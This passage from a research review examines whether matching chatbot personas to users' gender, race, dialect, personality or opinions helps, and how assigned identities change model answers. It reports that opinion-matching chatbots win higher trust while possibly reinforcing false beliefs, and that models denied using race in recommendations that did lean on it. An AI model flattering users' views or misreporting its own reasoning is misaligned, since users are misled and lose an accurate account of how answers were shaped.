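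The match improved a test score without making students like the tutor more, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. The score probably improved because an unfamiliar accent takes more effort to follow, which leaves less attention for the lesson. If so, the benefit would probably shrink as students got used to the voice. Do and colleagues suggest that women relied more on the narration and men on the pictures, but they did not test this. The study had only 15 students in each combination of gender and accent and used one voice per accent, so the quiz result needs to be replicated.

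Many speakers of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, also use standard American English every day. A chatbot that writes in their dialect may feel familiar, but it is unlikely to be easier to understand. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues asked 498 speakers of African American English and 487 users of queer slang to answer questions with the help of suggestions from a language model, which wrote either in standard American English or in the participant's own variety.

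Speakers of African American English and users of queer slang both relied more on the model that wrote in standard English than on the one that used their own dialect or slang. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard English model more and preferred it. Users of queer slang had a stronger sense of being with someone when the model used their slang.

People may use a dialect with friends and family without wanting to hear it from a company's product. Some of the women who tried the Ebony chatbot reacted similarly, finding "Dr. Ebony" patronising. An imitation of a dialect can also be inaccurate, and native speakers are the most likely to notice.

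The main behavioural measure was reliance, or how much people used the model's suggestions. Greater reliance helps users only when the suggestions are right. If a matched persona made people rely on a model more, researchers would still have to check whether those people also accepted more of its mistakes.

### Health assistants

In health, the most direct tests of racial matching come from the ALEX project. *A Pilot Study Examining the Efficacy of Delivering Colorectal Cancer Screening Messages* (2021) involved 1,363 Black and White adults who were behind on screening. Each saw an animated ALEX, a static version or a control message. Those who saw the animated version were more willing to talk to their doctor about screening than those in either other group. Racial matching affected screening intentions only when ALEX was static (p = 0.04).

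One interpretation is that race matters more when users have little else to go on. A static assistant consists of a photograph and some text, whereas an animated one speaks, gestures and responds to answers. This fits the therapy research, where race affects ratings less among clients who know their therapist than among people judging a staged scenario.

However, the Oakland experiment suggests the opposite, since talking with a Black doctor had a large effect there and seeing a photograph of one had none. The static result is also weak evidence. A significant effect in one condition and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the conditions differ, and p = 0.04 is weak evidence when researchers have looked for an effect in more than one place.

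The larger ALEX experiment described earlier, with 2,267 people, varied race, gender and animation separately. Users found the interactive version more credible and attractive than the static one, whatever their race, and it made the information feel more relevant. Racial matching may have made some White participants less favourable towards screening. Their odds of giving a more favourable answer about it were about 16% lower with a White ALEX (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.66 to 1.08).

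The researchers also tried to explain why matching affected intentions differently for Black and White participants. About three quarters of the difference disappeared after accounting for how attractive people found ALEX, while credibility explained only about 40%. These estimates are rough because the original difference may have been chance, but they support the suspicion that users were responding to a more attractive character. The two experiments also come from the same project and may share participants, so the larger one is not an independent check on the pilot.

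The same university, the University of Florida, registered a trial called *The United States Healthy Living Study*, with 2,105 participants listed. The record mentions an interest in racial concordance but describes all four groups as matched, so the trial can't show whether matching helps. Black and White participants received the screening information either from a virtual human or as text, and both versions matched their demographics. Comparing these groups can show whether a virtual human works better than text.

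There is even less evidence on matching in counselling chatbots. In 2020 Yuting Liao and Jiangen He tested racial mirroring, which means matching the chatbot's race to the user's, in therapeutic conversations. They reported that a match improved users' reactions, such as how close they felt to the chatbot, but they did not test whether it improved mental health. Research on human therapists gives little reason to expect a large clinical benefit.

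Matching by language has the most obvious practical value. In 2025 the American hospital group WellSpan Health and the company Hippocratic AI reported on calls in which an AI agent offered patients a home test for colorectal cancer in English or Spanish. About 18% of Spanish-speaking patients agreed to receive a test, compared with 7% of English speakers. The researchers had no data on how many people completed the test.

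Both groups were called in their own language, so the difference between them can't be the effect of doing that. The patients themselves may have differed. Spanish speakers may have missed earlier invitations because those were in English, while many of the English speakers may already have understood an offer and turned it down. The groups could also differ in age, insurance and previous contact with the hospital.

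To measure the effect of language, researchers would need to randomly assign Spanish speakers to either a call in Spanish or the hospital's usual outreach, such as an English letter or a call with an interpreter. The WellSpan calls still suggest that an AI agent can reach Spanish-speaking patients and interest a fair number of them in a test, which is useful for a hospital with few Spanish-speaking staff even if the persona has no effect.

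### The experiments side by side

The last column includes only what people learned or did, so intentions to get screened appear with the ratings.

| Study | What matched | Preference, ratings or intentions | Learning or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozogul and colleagues, 197 pupils | Gender | Girls and boys both gave higher ratings with the female tutor | No significant difference |
| Ozogul and colleagues, 334 pupils | Free choice of tutor | 89% chose their own gender; ratings no higher | No benefit when every pupil counts equally |
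| Makransky and colleagues, 66 pupils | Female scientist for girls, drone for boys | – | Large gains for girls, smaller and uncertain ones for boys |
| Baylor and Kim, 139 students | Ethnicity | Matched tutors more engaging and affable | No difference |
| Behrend and Thompson, 257 trainees | Race, gender and feedback style | Most engaged when race and gender both matched | No effect of appearance; higher scores with matched feedback |
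| Moreno and Flowerday, college students | Ethnicity | Lower ratings among those who chose a match | Lower scores among those who chose a match |
| Kim and Wei, 210 students | Gender and ethnicity, by choice | Students tended to choose a match | No effect of choice |
| Zhao and colleagues, 229 students | Race and gender | A few inconsistent effects of race | No difference |
| Do and colleagues, 60 students | Accent | No higher overall | Higher quiz scores, mainly for women; no difference on two other tests |
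| Basoah and colleagues, 985 people | Dialect or slang | Speakers of African American English preferred standard English | Less reliance on the matched model |
| *A Pilot Study Examining the Efficacy of Delivering Colorectal Cancer Screening Messages*, 1,363 adults | Race | Effect on intentions only with the static assistant | Not measured |
| Larger ALEX experiment, 2,267 adults | Race | Higher credibility for Black users relative to White ones; no significant effect on intentions | Not measured |
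| Liao and He, counselling chatbot | Race | Better reactions to a match | Not measured |
| WellSpan and Hippocratic AI calls | Language, for everyone | – | Spanish speakers accepted a test 2.6 times as often as English speakers; no unmatched group |

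## What happens when a chatbot is matched to a user's personality or opinions?

Matching a chatbot's personality or opinions to the user's changes its replies, so it is more likely than a new face to affect what the user gets out of the conversation.

Researchers first tried matching personality. Around 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee gave computer-generated speech an extroverted or introverted manner. According to Rahman and Desai's *Vibe Check* (2026), extroverts preferred the extroverted voice, though the effect was weaker with text. Later results conflicted: Isbister and Nass found that people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented rather than matched their own, and a more recent team found no significant benefit from giving a text-based health assistant its user's personality profile. Most of these experiments used prewritten dialogue. Language models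 allow a more realistic test because they can maintain a personality or an opinion in an open conversation.

### Matched opinions and higher ratings

Eder and colleagues tested both kinds of matching in the GPT-5 experiment described earlier. A representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK first answered questions about how extroverted they were and about one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research or limits on hate speech. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the chatbot (extroverted or introverted, for or against), so they could separate the effect of a shared opinion from that of a shared personality.

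After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The table shows standardised effects, meaning how many standard deviations a rating changes when the match improves by one standard deviation.

| Rating | Effect of matching opinions | Effect of matching personality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

For someone moderately in favour of a proposal, the published regression predicts a trust rating of about 3.7 for a chatbot that argued for it and 3.2 for one that argued against it. The difference is a *d* of roughly 0.4, close to the 0.46 that Cabral and Smith found when people judged a matched therapist in a staged scenario. Participants also found a chatbot that agreed with them warmer and more like themselves. But opinions accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation in ratings of competence, trust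 and satisfaction.

The researchers interpret this as similarity-attraction. A simpler explanation could also account for the ratings of competence and trust. Someone who thinks space exploration wastes money will think a chatbot that agrees is right and one that disagrees is wrong, and it is reasonable to trust a source that seems right. Either way, the ratings can't show which chatbot served its users better, because none of the five questions has an agreed answer.

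### Which chatbot changes more minds?

Participants rated the chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but their own opinions moved more after talking to one that disagreed. The researchers measured opinions before and after with the same four statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). Their regression gives these predictions:

opinion afterwards = 0.187 + 0.811 × opinion before (chatbot argued for)

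opinion afterwards = −0.214 + 0.896 × opinion before (chatbot argued against)

| Opinion before | After a chatbot that argued for | After a chatbot that argued against |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (moderately in favour) | +1.00 | +0.68 |
| −1 (moderately against) | −0.62 | −1.11 |

A disagreeing chatbot moved these users by 0.32 to 0.38 points, and an agreeing one by 0.11 at most.

A ceiling effect could explain some of this difference, since a person who already agrees completely can't agree any more. But Eder and colleagues are right that it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale. That figure slightly understates the problem, since people near the end also had little room to move, but the average shift was only 0.2 points, and most participants had room for that.

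Regression to the mean is a more serious alternative. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time, perhaps because they misread a statement or were in a combative mood, tend to give a milder one the second time. This makes a chatbot that disagrees with them look more persuasive than it is, and one that agrees with them look less persuasive than it is.

Suppose people who never talked to a chatbot would end up 85% as far from neutral as they began. A moderate supporter would then drift from +1 to +0.85 without any persuasion. Compared with that +0.85, the agreeing chatbot strengthened the supporter's view by 0.15 and the disagreeing one weakened it by 0.17. For a moderate opponent, the figures are 0.26 and 0.23. On this assumption, the two kinds of chatbot were about equally persuasive.

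The 85% is only an illustration, though it is plausible for four questions that people answer twice within ten minutes. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so it can't show how much drift there was. It does show that the chatbots influenced people, because participants with the same starting view ended up about 0.4 points apart depending on which side the chatbot took. But it can't settle whether users misjudged which chatbot influenced them more. If the drift was smaller than in this example, the disagreeing chatbot was more persuasive, but if it was larger, users were right that the agreeing chatbot was.

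In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with a similar result. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection, and assigned each a GPT-3.5 chatbot that always agreed with the student, always disagreed, or gave one argument for each side.

| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Replies expressing agreement in a later discussion with a person |
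|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% (16 of 27) | 31% |
| Balanced | 31% (9 of 29) | 39% |
| Reinforcing | 33% (9 of 27) | 49% |

The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, but the difference between the opposing and reinforcing ones narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.06, calculated from the counts). Oddly, a third of the students changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them. Some may have been unsure from the start, which would again suggest that people's answers shift without persuasion.

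Students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the others, although they often described its reasoning as strong. They more often called the reinforcing one friendly and kind. Each student then discussed the same question with a research assistant who took the opposite side. Those who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement more often. So a chatbot that shares a user's opinions may make the user more pleasant to the next person, a possible benefit that ratings of the chatbot would not measure.

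Neither experiment shows that users benefit from changing their minds. That depends on whether their original opinions were mistaken. Eder and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that matched those users' opinions would probably have earned better ratings and left them with false beliefs.

### Do introverts want an introverted chatbot?

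In the GPT-5 experiment, introverts and extroverts gave the extroverted chatbot similar ratings. Introverts rated the introverted chatbot lower than extroverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction, which is the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going with a partner who didn't take the lead. They also point out that most assistants are extroverted by default, so users may have come to expect extroversion.

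The prompt also changed traits other than introversion. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a personality questionnaire, the introverted version scored as less agreeable, less conscientious and less open-minded. Participants rated its warmth 3.03, compared with 3.42 for the extroverted version. It may therefore have seemed cold to introverted users who wanted a quiet chatbot.

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, found something closer to similarity-attraction, but only for extroverts. In one of three experiments, 97 people each chatted with an extroverted and an introverted version of GPT-4 and rated how similar, close and understood they felt. More extroverted people felt closer to the extroverted version (a correlation of 0.28), but extroversion was unrelated to how close people felt to the introverted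 version (0.02).

In this experiment extroverts, not introverts, responded to a match, whereas in the larger one extroverts were more tolerant of a mismatch than introverts were. The two results are hard to reconcile, but introverts did not favour an introverted chatbot in either experiment, so developers have no good evidence for giving one to every introvert.

### Copying a whole personality

In their final experiment, Castiello and colleagues measured 100 people on the "Big Five" personality traits, which are extroversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). Each person then talked to one version of GPT-4.1 that mirrored their scores and another that reversed them. People felt closer to the mirror version (*d* = 0.57), and 64% rated it above the reversed one.

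This is a medium-sized effect from an experiment with a preregistered main analysis, but the comparison is biased towards the mirror. People tend to describe themselves as considerate and dependable, so reversing their answers usually creates a rude and careless chatbot. The mirror versions wrote more positive messages (*d* = 1.0) and fewer negative ones. The preference for a mirror was also strongest among agreeable people, whose reversed chatbot would have been the most disagreeable. The researchers could have separated similarity from pleasantness by giving each person a mirror of somebody else who was equally agreeable.

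Rahman and Desai's experiment has a similar problem. They asked 150 Americans to plan a day in New York with one of three GPT-4o chatbots, which expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level (with emotional stability in place of neuroticism). They then calculated how closely each user's personality resembled the chatbot's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

match = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits) / √80

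| Chatbot | Median match with its users | Average trust (1 to 7) | Users who finished the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 5.30 | 44 of 50 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 5.79 | 41 of 50 |
| High | 0.54 | 5.52 | 45 of 50 |

Users who matched their chatbot more closely rated it higher, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.30 across six ratings. But the medium chatbot matched most people best because few people are extreme on every trait, and they may have liked it for other reasons. The low one was curt, and the high one opened an answer about cultural activities with "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!" Once the researchers accounted for which chatbot each person had used, the match explained at most an additional 2.5% of the variation in any rating. Only the increase for trust was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.049). The title of the university's own article in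 Northeastern Global News, *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*, is therefore too strong.

Users rated the medium chatbot, their favourite, clearly higher than the low one, but it didn't help more of them finish. The small differences in completion could easily be due to chance, and the ten-minute limit makes completion a crude test.

### Anxious users and anxious chatbots

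A chatbot could make an anxious person feel understood without making them less anxious. In the first of Castiello and colleagues' experiments, 89 people talked to two versions of GPT-4, one that wrote like an anxious person and one that wrote like a calm person. On average, people felt much closer to the calm version. More anxious participants felt closer to the anxious version than other participants did (a correlation of 0.30), but they felt no less close to the calm version than others did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anxious people would choose an anxious chatbot.

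Participants wrote more negative messages to the anxious version (*d* = 0.50), and the increase was greater among anxious participants. This may just be a normal part of sympathetic conversation, but an anxious chatbot and an anxious user could also reinforce each other's worry. That possibility is a reason to be careful with the researchers' suggestion that tailoring a model's apparent psychology to patients could improve their care. The researchers did not measure whether participants felt more or less anxious afterwards.

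### Users who come to resemble the chatbot

A user can also become more like the chatbot. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 Americans to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits before and after talking to GPT-4o for five to 15 minutes. The chatbot had its default personality, which the researchers measured by having it complete the same questionnaire 100 times.

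Among people who discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, the average gap between user and chatbot fell from about 21 points per trait to 19. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular online, it fell from 23 to 22, which was not statistically significant. People in the personal group also became slightly more like one another, and 72% of them said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

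The shift was small, at two points out of 100, and nobody checked whether it lasted. A pleasant conversation about oneself could also make people rate themselves more favourably, which would bring them closer to any chatbot with flattering scores even if they weren't imitating it. People whose self-image moved further towards the chatbot's also enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues believe that greater similarity made the conversation more enjoyable, but people who were enjoying themselves may have been more open to influence.

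Even a small shift can bias research on matching if researchers measure personality after the conversations, as Castiello and colleagues did for anxiety and extroversion in their first two experiments. Someone who got on well with the anxious chatbot might then have reported more anxiety, which would make it appear that anxious people like anxious chatbots. Castiello and colleagues avoided this in their mirror experiment by measuring personality first, as did Eder and colleagues.

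The drift could also be a concern with matched companions. A default chatbot may nudge an anxious user's self-image towards something calmer, but one matched to the user's anxiety wouldn't, and might make it harder for the user to see themselves differently. No experiment has tested this.

### Does a matched personality improve the work?

In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2026) measured both what people produced and what they thought of their partner. They paired 1,258 Americans with an AI agent to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace where both could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures, though only the human could submit an ad. Participants didn't learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI.

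The pairs made 7,266 ads. About 1,200 other people rated the text and pictures and said how likely they were to click. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared on people's screens nearly 5 million times.

The agent used GPT-4o, with a prompt that randomly made it high or low on each of the Big Five traits. Participants answered ten questions about their own. With five human traits and five AI traits, there are 25 combinations:

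expected quality = 5 effects of human traits + 5 effects of AI traits + 25 effects of particular pairings

For example, the pairing effect for extroverted people and conscientious AI is the extra difference a conscientious agent makes when its partner is extroverted. A general benefit of conscientious agents would appear among the five effects of AI traits instead.

With 25 tests at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, one or two would pass by chance even if pairings made no difference. Ju and Aral used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from smallest p-value to largest and gives each its own threshold. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.002 (0.05 / 25), the second below 0.004, the third below 0.006, and so on. The procedure accepts the last result that meets its threshold and every result ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of findings accepted this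 way should be false.

Three pairings had a significant effect on overall quality, and all three made it worse:

- extroverted people with a conscientious agent (corrected p below 0.001)
- conscientious people with an agreeable agent (p = 0.01)
- neurotic people with a conscientious agent (p = 0.049)

The paper's title is still defensible, because avoiding a bad pairing is an improvement. Ju and Aral's explanation for the bad pairings is less convincing. They suggest that conscientious and agreeable agents carried out people's ideas without questioning them. But in the chat logs, agreeable agents pushed back against conscientious people in 0.3% of messages, and disagreeable agents did so in 0.4%. A difference of one message in a thousand is unlikely to explain why the ads were worse.

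### Do different traits work better together?

Ju and Aral's results suggest that pairing a person and an AI agent with the same trait works better than pairing different traits. This contradicts another of their conclusions, that people and agents with different traits complement each other and perform better. The table lists every pairing they report as significant for text, pictures, likelihood of clicking or actual clicks.

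| | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait (5 pairings) | Extroverted with extroverted (text); conscientious with conscientious (text); neurotic with neurotic (clicks on X) | None |
| Different traits (20 pairings, human trait first) | Conscientious with open (pictures); open with conscientious (text) | Extroverted with conscientious; conscientious with agreeable; neurotic with conscientious; open with agreeable; agreeable with extroverted; agreeable with open |

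Three of the five same-trait pairings did better on some measure and none did worse. Among the 20 pairings of different traits, two did better and six did worse.

Ju and Aral set each AI trait separately, so a conscientious agent was as likely to be extroverted as introverted. The bad result for extroverted people with conscientious agents therefore doesn't show whether extroverts work better with agents like them. Only the same-trait pairings show that, and those effects should have been negative if opposites worked better together. Ju and Aral could test this directly by averaging all five same-trait effects, including the two that were not significant.

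This is the best evidence so far that matching a chatbot's personality to its user can improve an outcome. Unusually, no individual pairing significantly changed how people rated the teamwork. But there are several reasons for caution.

The agents' personalities barely showed in their messages. Ju and Aral scored the messages on features such as exclamation marks, cautious wording and requests for permission. Agents set high on a trait differed from those set low by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, the average high-trait score exceeds only about 55% to 57% of low-trait scores, so users would have struggled to tell the two apart. In Eder and colleagues' checks, by contrast, another AI correctly identified whether the chatbot was the extroverted or introverted version in 47 of 50 simulated conversations. If people could barely notice the agent's personality, they are unlikely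 to have worked better because it resembled their own.

The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each rater judged 40 ads, for a total of roughly 48,000 ratings, but the ads came from only 1,258 people, who made nearly six each with the same agent. A talented participant's ads would all tend to score well, so the p-values are reliable only if the analysis accounts for this.

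In the test on X, ads with higher-rated pictures drew more clicks and ads with higher-rated text cost less per click, so the ratings did track real performance. The only pairing with a clear effect of its own was neurotic people with neurotic agents, whose ads drew more clicks than their rated quality would predict (corrected p = 0.036). Ju and Aral corrected for multiple tests separately within each of their four performance measures, and a single correction for all 100 tests could raise that p-value to as much as 0.14. This pairing also used more directive language, which was associated with higher click ratings in their earlier work, but they don't claim that it caused the extra clicks.

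The prompts may have affected the ads without influencing the human partner, because the agent could write and edit the text itself. Extroverted agents improved the text on average and conscientious ones made it worse, regardless of who they worked with. A company could use that finding to choose one better persona for all its users without asking about their personalities.

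## Does giving a model an identity change the content of its answers?

A prompt that gives a chatbot a race, gender or age can change its advice, just as the personality prompts may have changed the text of the ads. A therapist has the same training whether or not they share a client's race, but a developer who matches a chatbot to each user changes the instructions behind every reply. A language model generates each word from all the preceding text, including the prompt, so "You are a Black nurse" may affect which treatments it mentions as well as how it greets the user.

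ALEX avoided this problem because every version followed a script. With a model that writes its own replies, a comparison of matched and unmatched users measures two things at once:

measured effect of a match = effect of the identity cue + effect of the changed content

If the matched users do better, they may have trusted the persona more, or they may just have received better advice. A later section covers how a trial can separate these two explanations.

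To choose a matching persona, the system has to store or infer the user's identity. If that information reaches the model, it can also change the advice, even when the persona stays the same.

### Personas that talk in stereotypes

Language models told to speak as members of a minority tend to talk a lot about belonging to it. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, on subjects such as their average day and their core values. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with the same demographics. Each model did this for each participant at four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with occupation and relationship status, which made 1,512 personas (126 × 3 × 4).

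The researchers looked for words that were more common in each group's answers than in White answers, beyond what chance would explain. For Hispanic personas these included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", while for real Hispanic participants they included "technical", "science" and "hope". Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* gives the example of a 50-year-old African American woman, whose persona talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care, though a real person might mention only one or two of these.

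The stereotypes were mostly flattering. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas' answers scored 0.81 for positive tone, compared with 0.48 for the real participants' answers. A filter for insults would miss this kind of stereotyping.

The researchers also measured how much answers varied within each group:

diversity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of answers

| Group | Personas given only a race | Real people |
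|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

The published scores are higher than this formula allows, since the average for a large set of texts can't go much above 1. They are probably on a doubled scale, and only comparisons between them are meaningful. Real people varied about equally in every group, but the White personas varied much more than the other personas.

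The comparison with real people is not quite fair. Nobody asked the participants to write as members of their race, whereas every prompt assigned the model a race, and some specified nothing else. When the prompt included a full profile, the personas varied somewhat more and the differences between races shrank but were still about three times as large as among real people. The gap between White and minority personas is stronger evidence because those prompts differed only in the race they named.

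Participants in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) could also tell AI-written personas from human-written ones, and found the AI's more positive and more stereotypical. A user who wants an identity-matched persona may therefore get a stereotyped one. But these studies asked models to describe people, so they don't show that a Black persona gives worse advice about blood pressure, for example.

### Does a persona make the model less accurate?

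*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested four models with 19 personas and found that some personas made the models reason worse. Newer results are more mixed.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, told three models "From now on, you are" followed by one of 23 identities, and then set them tasks such as shopping online, querying a database and playing a card game. The card game showed the largest changes:

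| Model | No persona | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 57.9 |

In the card game, 17 of the 18 scores for the six racial and geographic personas were below the baseline. The biggest drop, 26.2 points, came when DeepSeek-V3 played as someone "from Africa". Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes, but a stereotype doesn't easily explain why the White persona scored lowest of the six for Qwen3 and highest for DeepSeek. The baseline left out the opening exchange, so the exchange may have caused part of the drop. A fairer baseline would have kept it and assigned no identity. On the database and computer-operation tasks, most scores moved by less than five points.

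Giving a model a name can change how well it performs. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine freely downloadable models a name, such as Fatima or Victor, or a favourite colour, and tested them on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. These details significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

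However, the researchers scored each model by its worst result among 12 names or six colours. Even if names made no difference, the worst of 12 would show a significant drop by chance in up to about a quarter of tasks. A separate analysis that did not pick out the worst result still found a significant average drop, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones.

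Matching by age or education carries a more obvious risk. In *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), six models answered difficult science, law and engineering questions as experts, laypeople or children. Expert personas did not reliably raise accuracy. The layperson and child personas often lowered it, but their prompts strongly encouraged mistakes. One described "a young child who thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up". A tutor that only looks 12 won't necessarily have this problem, but a developer who tells the model that it *is* 12 should test its accuracy.

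A local identity also doesn't reliably give a model local knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the customs of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, with and without personas such as a married woman from one of two Igbo states. The personas raised GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points, barely changed GPT-OSS 120B's score and lowered the scores of several other models. The language of the questions mattered far more. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 99% in English and 46% in Igbo.

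All these experiments used outdated models, and newer models may stereotype less because they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models but made little difference in Gemini and Llama.

A change in content can also help users. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), models told to consider a persona with no formal education wrote much simpler text than they did for one with a degree. A patient who left school early might understand a matched persona better just because its text is simpler, though a model can also write plainly without a persona.

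### When the model knows who the user is

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the universities a chatbot recommends to a high-school student may depend on whether the student seems to be Black. When the request gave no sign of race, the chatbot recommended prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly White students. The list included historically Black colleges when the student added "I am Black". Mentioning volunteer work for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities also shifted the recommendations, although the student had not asked the chatbot to consider race.

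The researchers sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. They calculated what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race, then asked the model whether race had influenced its answer. The table shows the average share of Black people in the places recommended to Black users.

| | No identity in the request | Identity given, model denied using race | Identity given, model said it used race |
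|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, universities | 9.4% | 11.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, neighbourhoods | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, universities | 8.7% | 9.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, neighbourhoods | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The denials were wrong on average, since those recommendations still leaned towards the user's race. But denials generally came with small shifts and acknowledgments with large ones, so the answers were still somewhat informative. Dialect alone had little or no effect on the recommendations.

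It's hard to say which of these answers is biased. A Black student may be glad to hear about historically Black colleges, or may resent the assumption. Leaving race out isn't neutral either, because the default recommendations were close to what White users got. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot should at least tell users when their identity has affected its answer.

Evidence from newer models suggests that storing a user's identity does less harm than researchers predicted. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports a test in which a chatbot's memory held one line about the user, for example that they had left school at 15, had a low income or spoke English as a second language. The researchers predicted that this would make some models omit information needed for a decision at least 10 percentage points more often. The largest increase was 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15), for Gemini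 with a user whose second language was English, and most of the other increases could have been due to chance. A stored preference raised Gemini's omission rate far more, from 16% to 64%. Matching how a user likes to be answered may therefore be riskier than knowing who the user is.

A user's identity can still affect how a model reaches its answer. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorted each step of four models' written reasoning by the value it appealed to. Storing an attribute such as the user's age, occupation or disability changed the mix of values by a medium to large amount, even when the final answer looked sensible. Some of this change is probably desirable, since good advice for an 80-year-old should weigh different things from advice for a student. But a developer who reads only the final answers could miss undesirable changes in the reasoning.

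A developer can avoid much of this by having the app use a stored profile to select the persona's voice and portrait, without putting the user's race into the prompt.

### What users want, and what they get

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans which of 60 everyday requests they would like a chatbot to personalise. Two thirds wanted it for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and a fifth for help with Python code. Few wanted tailoring by race, which Black participants chose for 16.7% of requests and White participants for 11.1%. Women wanted tailoring by gender for 23.0% of requests and men for 19.9%.

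Black participants also worried more than White participants about getting stereotyped answers (6.4 vs. 3.6 on a ten-point scale) and generic answers (6.2 vs. 4.8). Women worried more than men about both. The researchers call this a double bind because a Black user who lets the chatbot consider race risks getting a stereotyped answer, while one who doesn't may get answers designed for somebody else.

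The survey also varied the chatbot's apparent race. Participants saw Kate, a White woman, Imani, a Black woman, or no face. Black participants wanted more race-based tailoring from Kate than from Imani, while White participants wanted more from Imani than from Kate. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that people read a chatbot's face as a sign of whom the product is for. A Black user who sees Kate may feel the need to correct for a White default. If so, a matched face could reassure users that the answers already suit them, whether or not they do.

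To see how chatbots actually answer, the researchers had another 800 people put 13 set questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in spring 2025. The answers hardly differed by race. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. ChatGPT told almost everyone it advised on cuisines to try Italian and Mexican, and only four people were offered Ethiopian.

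Artificial prompts gave very different results. When the researchers used Kantharuban and colleagues' method and added "Keep in mind that I am Black", GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White ones. It recommended the film to only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black. The added phrase is practically an instruction to use race, so the difference isn't surprising. The real accounts may also have contained little about the user's race, and ChatGPT's memory has expanded since then. A developer who writes a race into the prompt would probably get results closer to those from the artificial prompts.

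People may not know what they are agreeing to when they turn personalisation on. In the ChatGPT group, 68% had not known that ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories about them. After seeing the list, 91% said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. However, the researchers had told everyone to switch it on, so some may have been returning to their old settings.

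Users can't reliably find out what information a chatbot has about them by asking it. Of the ChatGPT users who had entered their name in its settings, 39% were told that it didn't know their name.

### A name and a dialect are different signals

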